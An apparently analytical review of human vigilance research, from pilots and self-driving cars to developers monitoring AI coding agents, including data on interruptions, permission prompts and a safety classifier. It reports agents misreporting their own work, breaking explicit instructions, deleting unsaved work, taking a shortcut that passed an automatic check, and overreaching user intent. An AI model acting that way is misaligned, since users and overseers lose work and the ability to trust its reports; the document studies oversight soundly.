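The same 16 pilots flew further segments that tested how well they managed without automation. Only two said they at least sometimes practised flying without both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows them where to steer. They still flew well by hand. When flying an arrival from the basic instruments, they went off course on one of 48 assigned courses. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude five times in 48, compared with once when the autopilot flew.

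The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer and its map. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed this test without an error. None had recently practised with the older navigation equipment, but all except one could tune it correctly, and their difficulty was in working out where they were and what came next.

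The researchers also disabled the system that warns pilots of faulty instruments and made some instruments fail. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong when their altimeter lagged, but five did not check it against another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit became false, all 16 again remarked on the problem, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times before resolving the problem.

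These results don't prove that automation eroded the pilots' skills, because the researchers had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that flew without automation. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) provided more direct evidence of forgetting. They trained pilots to proficiency, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots retained their hand-eye skills well but became significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

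Bainbridge expected both manual skill and knowledge of the process to fade. The pilots' results suggest that knowledge fades more easily, at least among people who once learned the manual skill thoroughly. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), which fits the idea that following the computer's work preserves the skill. But with only 16 pilots, the correlation could simply mean that some were more careful than others. Developers may similarly lose the ability to keep a whole system in mind before they lose the ability to write a correct line of code.

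### The parts of a takeover

Car takeovers can be over in seconds, so researchers time them closely. The driver's job depends on the level of automation, which the engineering body SAE International defines. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in whenever necessary. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. Level 2 resembles watching an agent feed, while Level 3 is more like working with an agent that asks for help, except that the car keeps moving while it waits for the driver.

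Suppose a car is driving itself towards a broken-down vehicle that it can't get around. Its driver has to do several things, some of which overlap:

- Notice the takeover request or the obstacle.
- Look at the road.
- Put their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals.
- Understand the situation and choose whether to brake or steer.
- Carry out that choice without hitting anything.

Takeover time, the usual measure, covers only part of this sequence, and a driver may still crash after it ends. It runs from the request or hazard to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers often define as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

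Getting physically ready to drive is the part of a takeover that varies least. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites two studies in which the time this took changed little between situations, perhaps because the step is largely reflexive. The review therefore measures takeover time until the driver's first deliberate input rather than until their hands reach the wheel.

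### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the influences on takeover time. Its baseline is a driver at Level 3 who is doing a visual task without holding anything, hears an urgent takeover request and doesn't have to consider other traffic. Each of the other rows changes one of these conditions.

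| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| No visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| The driver must consider other traffic | 2.58 seconds |
| The request makes no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 seconds |

The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. Holding a device multiplies the time by e^0.231, or about 1.26, and having to consider traffic multiplies it by about 1.20. With both, a driver would take about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds.

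Urgency makes the largest difference in the table, and people who have more time generally use it. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how quickly drivers can take over from how quickly they want to. In Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's 2017 simulator experiment, 26 people travelling at a simulated 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing was wrong, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The longest times show that people may choose to take much longer than they need.

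Eriksson and Stanton advised designers to consider the whole range of takeover times, not just the average, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The slowest drivers are the most likely to run out of time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 100 would need more than ten seconds.

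The average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for a driver's first emergency. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time in an experiment, and many experiments tested each driver several times. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

Takeovers can be faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. They take the gap as a sign that simulators and real cars can give substantially different times. But the manufacturers' drivers were presumably trained to expect problems, which may explain as much of the gap as the use of real cars does.

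### Fast takeovers and good ones

Drivers who take over quickly may do so badly. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers acted after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds' warning and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. But studies generally find that drivers take over less well when they have less warning. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which short warnings or heavy mental workload led drivers to respond quickly but hazardously, braking or steering too hard.

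Liang and colleagues estimated how much time drivers need to complete a manoeuvre after their first input. They took ten studies that recommended a warning time and subtracted the drivers' typical takeover time from each recommendation. Drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to make their first input, and the recommended warnings left them another 6.00 seconds. Drivers may need even more time, because in eight of the ten studies the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tested, and a longer one might have worked better.

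Longer warnings help only up to a point. Drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm because they can't yet see anything wrong. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the warning gets longer and then get worse. They base this on a qualitative comparison of studies, which doesn't show where the peak is. Researchers also disagree about what makes a takeover good, and the review found 38 different measures. Under one of them, a driver who keeps well clear of an obstacle succeeds even if that takes abrupt braking.

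A developer who takes over from an AI agent is usually under less time pressure than a driver. A car keeps moving after it hands over control, but an agent stops when interrupted, so the developer can usually take as long as they like to work out what happened. But in both cases, pressing a stop button or turning the wheel quickly doesn't show that the person can complete the takeover.

### When the car does not ask

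Takeover times provide little information about people who have to notice a problem for themselves. Of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis, 486 came from experiments in which the car issued a takeover request. An AI agent doesn't issue such a request when it fails to detect that the command it is running is harmful.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. They responded more slowly as the drive went on, and by the end they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also found the monitoring demanding and stressful, as people do in laboratory vigilance tasks.

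In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee said of a follow-up study that drivers need to stay alert and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". Newer evidence is less clear. *Mind the road* (2025) compared manual driving with partial automation in a simulator while recording participants' brain activity. Response times to hazards did not change overall during the drive, though they rose slightly under partial automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving. This effect was in the same direction as Greenlee's results but much smaller.

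Some drivers look at a hazard in time but still act late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes a simulator experiment with pedestrians who might step into the road. When a pedestrian stepped out, drivers using partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. The researchers found little sign that automation changed when drivers first looked at the pedestrians. The one significant difference, for a pedestrian who did not step out, may have been due to chance.

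Most manual drivers acted before they had to, for example by slowing down early. A driver supervising a car has a reason to wait, because the car may be about to brake by itself. Someone watching an agent faces the same uncertainty. If the agent opens the wrong file, it may correct itself on the next step, in which case interrupting it early would waste time. But waiting to find out leaves less time to stop a harmful command.

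### Crashing with eyes on the road

Victor and colleagues (2018) show in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that this kind of waiting can be dangerous. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation and had to intervene if necessary. After 30 minutes, a vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag in the way.

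To keep the drivers engaged, the researchers used reminders to supervise the car and gave explicit instructions about what the system couldn't do and about the driver's responsibility for supervising it. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into the object while looking at it. *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a Volvo Cars presentation (Ljung Aust, 2020), gives the same count.

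Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected the automation to do and what it did. These drivers were already looking at the road and holding the wheel when the emergency began, so they had completed the early stages of a takeover. But they did not understand that they had to act. After half an hour of faultless automated driving, they had good reason to expect the car to deal with the object.

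The 28% figure is not an estimate of how often such drivers would crash on public roads. With 76 drivers, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. People on a test track may also assume the researchers won't let them come to harm, and some may have thought a garbage bag was safe to hit. Even if these beliefs explain some of the crashes, the experiment still shows that drivers can look at a hazard with their hands on the wheel and not respond.

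A developer could read the deletion command, recognise the live address and still assume the agent had a reason for using it. This failure differs from a lapse of attention, and it may be more relevant for people watching capable agents. To interrupt in time, the developer has to believe the agent might be about to make a mistake it won't correct itself.

### The crash in Tempe

In the best-known fatal crash of a self-driving test car, the human operator in the driver's seat was not watching the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

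According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in that situation and relied on the operator to intervene.

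The operator was looking down towards a phone until about one second before the car hit Herzberg, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Taking about a second to go from looking up to turning the wheel is very fast for a takeover, but the operator looked up too late for a fast takeover to prevent the crash.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that supervising drivers need time to regain awareness of their surroundings, and that a sudden failure may not give them enough. This is a good reason not to blame every driver who fails to take over, but it applies less well to the Tempe crash, because the Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid it or make it less severe.

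The Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by the phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber relied on the operator to catch the system's mistakes but had no effective way to ensure that the operator was watching.

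## How much of an agent run people watch

The developer in the example run watched a single turn for twenty minutes. Very few real turns last that long, and many developers would not have watched this one. Interviews, surveys, screen recordings and logs of coding sessions give some idea of what there is to watch and how much of it people look at.

### Feeds and radar screens

A person watching Mackworth's clock knew exactly what to look for and had to keep looking. An agent feed differs in almost every respect.

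| | Mackworth's clock | A coding agent's feed |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | A double jump of the pointer | Any step that is wrong for this task |
| Pace | 60 steps a minute, evenly spaced | Tool calls in bursts, with pauses |
| Looking away | The signal is gone within a second | The text stays on the screen, but the action has already happened |
| Responding | Press a key and keep watching | Interrupt the agent and stop the work |

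The feed's meaning could help a watcher who understands the task anticipate what should come next, but text takes far longer to inspect than a pointer. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

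Coding agents take fewer steps per prompt, on average, than the agent in the example run. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish logs of their work with coding agents. The sessions contain 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user prompts, or about nine calls per prompt and 111 per session. The developer's example run had 120 calls in one turn, slightly more than the average for a whole session.

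Agents also tend to make their calls in a rough order, first reading and searching files, then editing and building. The last calls in a turn are most often commands to Git, the software that records changes to code, for example to save or publish the work. A watcher may therefore see a quick burst of harmless calls first and have stopped reading closely by the time the consequential ones appear. In 48% of Claude Code sessions, the agent also handed at least one task to another agent, which can leave the user with more than one stream of work to follow.

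A developer watching an agent can stop it, whereas a radar observer can't stop what they are watching. But Passi and Singh point out that a pause button helps only someone who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

### No agreed definition of an error

The researcher in a vigilance experiment decides what counts as a signal. The closest equivalent in a real coding session is a complaint from the user, and researchers differ in how they count complaints.

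In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found 0.051 visible breakdowns per user turn in command-line tools and 0.132 in code editors. About two thirds of the command-line sessions came from an early release of SWE-chat, yet Baumann's group had found that users pushed back against the agent's work in 41% of turns in that release.

Much of this eightfold gap comes from the definitions. Baumann and colleagues count every prompt that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure, including those where the user has changed their mind. Tang and colleagues count each breakdown once, however many prompts the user writes about it. They also discarded almost half of the candidate breakdowns their software found, because the conversations didn't support them.

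On the stricter count, a visible problem occurs about once every 20 user turns on the command line and once every eight in an editor. At nine tool calls per turn, the command-line figure is roughly one problem per 180 calls, which is fairly close to the signal rate on Mackworth's clock. The comparison is loose because many problems don't occur in any single call and the logs include only those that users complained about.

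The most common problems, more than one of which could occur in the same episode, were breaking an explicit instruction (38% of episodes), misreading what the user wanted (27%), misreporting the agent's own work (23%) and writing faulty code (18%). A watcher who hasn't kept the original request in mind may not notice a step that breaks it. Misreporting is worse for a watcher because the commentary in the feed is also wrong. Malformed commands and similar slips, which often produce an error message, appeared in only 3% of episodes.

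In about 90% of episodes, the only harm to the user was lost effort and trust, and another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven of the 16,118 episodes, or one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one case, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Live watching matters most for these errors because review comes too late, but they are also the rarest. The true number is probably higher, because developers don't complain about damage they haven't noticed, such as missing customer records.

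### How long people would have to watch

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell slightly.

More recent figures come from SWE-chat, which covers January to September 2026. Among its Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, the 90th percentile was under a minute and a half, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These figures don't show that typical turns became shorter, because Anthropic measured all interactive use of Claude Code, while SWE-chat includes only people who chose to publish their logs. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the code repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Within SWE-chat, the median stayed fairly stable.

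In laboratory studies, about half of the decline in detection appears within the first 15 minutes. At least nine in ten turns in SWE-chat end well before then, too soon for a classic vigilance decrement to develop, though the longest turns last easily long enough for one.

Long turns also take up a disproportionate share of people's time. In a typical set of 1,000 SWE-chat turns, the shorter 500 would last less than three hours in total, and the longest would last about 55 minutes. It is unclear how many turns exceed 15 minutes. Baumann and colleagues also report mean turns of 3.5 minutes for prompts about understanding or testing code and 6.3 minutes for prompts about writing it. These means are hard to reconcile with such a low 90th percentile, unless they include other agents with much longer turns.

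Short turns can still add up to a long watch. The average SWE-chat session has about 13 prompts, so a developer who reads the feed during every turn may be monitoring on and off all afternoon. Writing the next prompt breaks the monotony and may restore attention, but Robison's experiment showed that brief breaks don't always help.

The figures for Claude Code cover interactive sessions, in which a user is at least nominally present. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features for running agents in the background or on a schedule, and describes setups where people step in only when something fails. There may be nobody watching these runs, however long they last.

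### Automatic approval and interruptions

Claude Code users can turn on full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. In these sessions, users have to notice a bad action in the feed to stop it, unless some other safeguard blocks it.

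Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore takes the interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

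Claude Code still asked for approval by default at the time, which complicates this interpretation, because part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to their taste. If automatic approval were the default, the figure would count beginners who had never opened the settings as people who let the agent run. The feed would also become the main live check for people who haven't yet learned what to look for.

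Interruptions could become more common even if people watched no more closely, because users who would have refused an action at a permission prompt must interrupt the agent when approval is automatic. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

Some of the difference between experienced users and beginners may have existed from the start, because the experienced users used the agent unusually often. The data covers accounts created after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

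The reasons people interrupt are better evidence. Anthropic used its Claude model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Other common reasons, such as a slow agent or changed requirements, made up 36%. Experienced users interrupt about nine turns in 100. If the same shares apply to them, only about three of those nine interruptions are to correct the agent or supply missing context.

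Even those three corrections reveal little about how well people watch unless we also know how many errors they missed. If four turns in 100 contained an error that a watcher could have caught, people would be catching three-quarters of them, but if 15 did, they would be catching only a fifth.

In 14.7% of interrupted turns in SWE-chat, the agent had just finished a plan and was about to start carrying it out when the user interrupted, although this step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. The user had a complete plan to read at a natural stopping point, so interrupting there is closer to reviewing a document than to catching a bad command while the agent is working.

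People in SWE-chat interrupted 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed fairly stable from January to September. They pushed back in the next prompt after roughly 46% of turns, about ten times as often. The 46% is approximate because the software that identified pushback agreed with human judges in only 79% of test cases. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most correction happens after the agent has stopped. This is partly because a 20-second turn leaves little time to interrupt and some faults become visible only when the user tries the result.

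Interruptions are good evidence that some users notice things while an agent is working, but weak evidence of sustained monitoring. A person who returns from making coffee, sees that the agent is stuck and stops it produces the same record as one who has read every line of its output.

### What developers say they do

Interview and survey findings seem to conflict on whether developers watch agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly. These developers rarely monitored agents live, and most looked at the agent's reasoning only when something prompted them to. When they did look, they skimmed. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

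The two results conflict less than they appear to. The survey figure doesn't show how often or how long people watched, so a developer who glances at the feed twice a day could give the same answer as one who follows every step. The interviewed developers also intervened at times, but they relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. Many of them could truthfully have said that they watched and stepped in when necessary.

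The studies also covered different people at different times. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company. Wu's group ran their survey in August and September 2026 and recruited more widely; about a third of the sample were freelance or independent developers. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that their participants had little reason to watch because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. If so, people may watch more now that agents take on longer work, but they may just as well use a long run to do something else.

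Other answers in the survey suggest that developers don't watch very closely. Only 20% reported logging or auditing the agent's actions, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. When Wu and colleagues asked why people intervened, 65% chose the agent misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction, 51% chose it changing more than they had requested, and only 34% chose it being about to run a risky or destructive command. This suggests that developers mostly get practice at noticing when an agent has drifted off course over several steps, rather than at spotting a single bad command. Risky commands are rarer than misunderstandings, so the lower figure doesn't show that people overlook them.

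Stopping an agent can also create extra work. One developer in the interviews said that an agent doesn't get back on track when given new directions partway through, so the developer has to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. A developer with a mild doubt may reasonably let the agent finish and then check the result.

### What recordings and fieldwork show

Screen recordings can show how much people watch an agent without relying on their own estimates. In March 2026, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen recorded ten experienced developers for up to two hours and 15 minutes as they used GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, on an unfamiliar application. The researchers noted when each developer was visibly watching the agent read files, edit them or run commands (*Beyond the Prompt*, 2026).

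The researchers sorted the developers into four groups by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain it. The groups' average watching time ranged from about 11% to 38% of the session, though two of the groups contained only one person each. The average across all ten developers was about 19%, or 26 minutes of a full-length session. One developer watched for almost 40% of the session.

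These percentages are shares of the whole session, including time when the agent wasn't working, so they don't show how much of each run people followed. They may also overstate attention because, as Qiao and colleagues warn, a developer can leave a window open while looking elsewhere. The developers also knew researchers were recording them, and they had a set task and a time limit. They would probably have watched less at their own desks, with messages to answer and other work to do.

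The five developers who explained their work better afterwards had watched for about 27% of the session, compared with 11% for the other five. Watching may have helped them understand the work, or people who wanted to understand it may have chosen to watch. With so few people, the difference could also be due to chance.

In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers test how well agents perform ordinary scientific tasks. They set a task, let the agent run without watching it continuously, then examine its output and the record of what it did.

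In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly before combining them, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure afterward. Someone watching live could have seen the same steps, but would have had to know why the average for each fly mattered and notice that the agent had skipped it while the agent kept working.

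In another task, the lead researcher used a simple graph to check whether an agent was tracking a walking fly's legs correctly. The left and right legs should move alternately, so if the lines on the graph don't alternate, something has gone wrong. This check takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading the log, but it can miss errors. For example, the graph can look plausible even when every label is off by one video frame.

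The laboratory's practice fits the interviews, but it adds less support than an unrelated study would because Samir Passi co-wrote both studies. The team's job was also to evaluate agents, which gave them more reason than most users to study the records afterwards. Still, the recordings, interviews and fieldwork all suggest that people look at agents intermittently. Few seem to keep the unbroken watch that Mackworth studied, so a developer may miss a bad command because they weren't looking when it ran, before any vigilance decrement could affect them.

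### Brain activity while working with an agent

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how engaged people are when an agent does the coding. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through the scalp, to record the brain activity of 11 students. Each student worked for 20 minutes with a chat assistant that suggested changes and for 20 minutes with an agent that edited the files itself. One session was on the student's own project and the other on an unfamiliar one.

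The researchers estimated mental load by dividing the strength of theta brain waves at the front of the head by the strength of alpha waves towards the back. They divided this ratio by its value at rest and took the natural logarithm, so a score of 0 means the same load as resting. On students' own projects, the median score was 0.94 with the agent and 0.67 with the chat assistant. On the unfamiliar project, the medians were 0.49 with the agent and 0.25 with the chat assistant. In both cases, the theta-to-alpha ratio was about 30% higher with the agent.

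The researchers also compared activity on the left and right sides of the forehead, as a sign of whether someone felt drawn to a task or wanted to withdraw from it. When students used the agent, this measure stayed close to neutral, even on their own projects. It leaned strongly to one side in 5% of readings with the agent, compared with 21% with the chat assistant. Schutz and colleagues conclude that the students were indifferent to the outcome when the agent did the work.

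A study of students wearing a headset with dry electrodes suggests that working with an agent is both tiring and unengaging, much as people describe laboratory vigilance tasks, but the evidence is thin. The headset failed to record usable signals in two sessions, so the results for agents on students' own projects come from only three people. Each student tried only two of the four combinations of tool and project, so any comparison of the tools on the same kind of project is between different students. Dry electrodes also produce noisier signals than laboratory equipment, and a neutral reading is only indirect evidence of indifference.

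The experiment also provides little evidence about watching a feed. The researchers analysed writing prompts, reading the AI's output, reading code and checking the running application, but had no separate category for watching the agent work. Mental load differed most between the tools while students wrote prompts (0.81 with the agent and 0.39 with the chat assistant) and only slightly while they read the AI's output (0.56 and 0.49). Most of the extra effort therefore seems to have come from instructing the agent and checking its results. The researchers compared tools, projects and activities, but not earlier and later minutes, so their results can't show whether attention declined over the 20 minutes.

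## How well people catch an agent's mistakes as a session goes on

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared how often people stopped a dangerous command early and late in a session. They answered permission prompts rather than watching a feed. Other experiments have tested how well people review an agent's finished code or supervise an agent on video.

### One dangerous command

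Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

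Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Those who saw it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

That is a steep fall, but most of the misses happened because the refusal rate was already low at the start. If 17% of testers had refused throughout, about 179 would have stopped the command instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved it.

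The testers had little to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and they may have assumed that a study wouldn't let them do real damage. A developer with a customer database to protect would probably be more careful, at least at first.

Some testers may also have read the command without understanding what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Anthropic's commands were supposed to be easier to recognise, but commands that are obvious to a security engineer may still confuse other people.

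The rarity of dangerous commands probably mattered too. Each tester saw only one among what could be dozens of harmless commands, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In two smaller experiments, harmful requests were common and people refused many more of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people without software backgrounds to allow or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 20 people conventional approval prompts for 12 actions each, half of them unsafe.

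| Experiment | Share of prompts that were harmful | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 45% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Yan | 39% | 60% | 5.9% | 1.81 |
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported | Unknown |

The harmful actions in Yan's experiment were mild by comparison. One was buying $12 of travel insurance, which 22 of the 34 people refused. Anthropic's testers may have been no worse at telling good actions from bad, but much less ready to refuse. With the same sensitivity as Hossain's participants (a d′ of 1.26), they would refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands if they also refused about 0.9% of harmless ones, a plausible rate for someone trying to finish a coding task. But the actions, the people and the wording of the prompts all differed between the experiments, so we can't attribute the whole gap to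 rarity.

### Whether the fall is a vigilance decrement

Because Anthropic counted prompts rather than minutes, we can't compare the timing of the fall with the 20 to 35 minutes over which detection usually declines in the laboratory. Fifty prompts might take ten minutes or two hours, depending on the task.

The task also differs from a vigilance task because the dangerous command stayed on the screen until the tester answered. Approving prompts is closer to Robertson's test, where pressing the key soon becomes automatic. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. These are self-reports, but they support the idea that the same person gets worse over time.

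Anthropic's figures alone can't show that people become less careful as a session goes on. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early refusal rate of 17% and the late rate of 5% come from different people. Testers who approve everything at once get through more prompts than those who read them, so hurried testers may have been more common among those who reached 50 prompts. Suppose careful testers refuse half of all dangerous commands, early or late, and hurried testers refuse none. If 34% of the early group and 10% of the late group were careful, the refusal rates would be 17% and 5% without anyone becoming less careful. Anthropic could have ruled this out by using sessions of equal length and choosing at random when each tester saw the command, but it does not report doing so.

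The late group may also have been small. Unless testers in the middle of their sessions refused more often than those at the start, at most about 300 of the 1,053 could have seen the command after 50 prompts. The 5% would then represent 15 refusals or fewer.

Even if the same people did get worse, the cause may be the rarity of dangerous commands rather than time. A tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts has reason to expect another. The same doubt applies to Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, which had a single automation failure. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing some testers a few dangerous commands early on. If those testers still got worse, rarity would be a poor explanation.

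### What the missing false alarms could hide

Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the testers, which is the biggest gap in the results. Without one, we can't tell whether they had become worse at recognising a dangerous command or more reluctant to refuse anything.

The formulas for d′ and c show how much depends on this. Suppose testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in a session. The table gives two possibilities for what happened later.

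| | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused (assumed) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| After 50 prompts, if false alarms stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| After 50 prompts, if false alarms fall too | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |

In the second row, testers have lost nearly all their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. They refuse 5% of the dangerous commands and 3% of the harmless ones, which is close to refusing at random. In the third row, they can tell the two apart as well as before, and the only change is that they are less willing to refuse.

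A third possibility is that testers read fewer prompts as the session went on. If they approve every prompt they don't read, and read 29% as many late in the session as early, the share of dangerous commands they refuse falls from 17% to 5% and the false alarm rate falls from 3% to about 0.9%. The formulas would then give a d′ of 0.73, wrongly indicating a modest loss of sensitivity.

One tester's answers couldn't show which row is closest to the truth. Over 50 harmless prompts, a false-alarm rate of 3% means one or two refusals, and 0.5% means one refusal for every four testers. But a few hundred testers would have answered thousands of harmless prompts between them, which is enough to tell these rates apart. If the vendor kept those answers, Anthropic could probably identify the closest row.

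### The comparison with a classifier

Anthropic ran the experiment to compare people with auto mode, a feature of Claude Code that replaces most permission prompts. In auto mode, a classifier, which is itself an AI model, checks commands before they run and decides whether to allow or block them. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and this rate did not change with session length.

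Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having a tester review the commands that the classifier let through would therefore have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through. The 5% figure is based on just six refusals, but it is a reason not to assume that a person will catch what the software misses.

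Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, a change it made a week later. The company has an interest in fewer interruptions, since they let its agents do more work. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment, though not a reason to think the counts are wrong. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the commands. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation of the related claim that auto mode stops attackers from hijacking the agent with instructions hidden in what it reads.

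There is some evidence about false alarms for the classifier, but not for the testers. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A command that someone has swapped into a prompt may be an easier test, because this error is less likely when the command has little to do with the user's request.

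The deletion in the developer's run would have been harder for the classifier to catch. In that earlier account, Anthropic said the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls. Its input would have included the developer's request to delete duplicates from a test copy, and it might have detected that the address had changed. But its input would not have included the settings file that showed which address was live.

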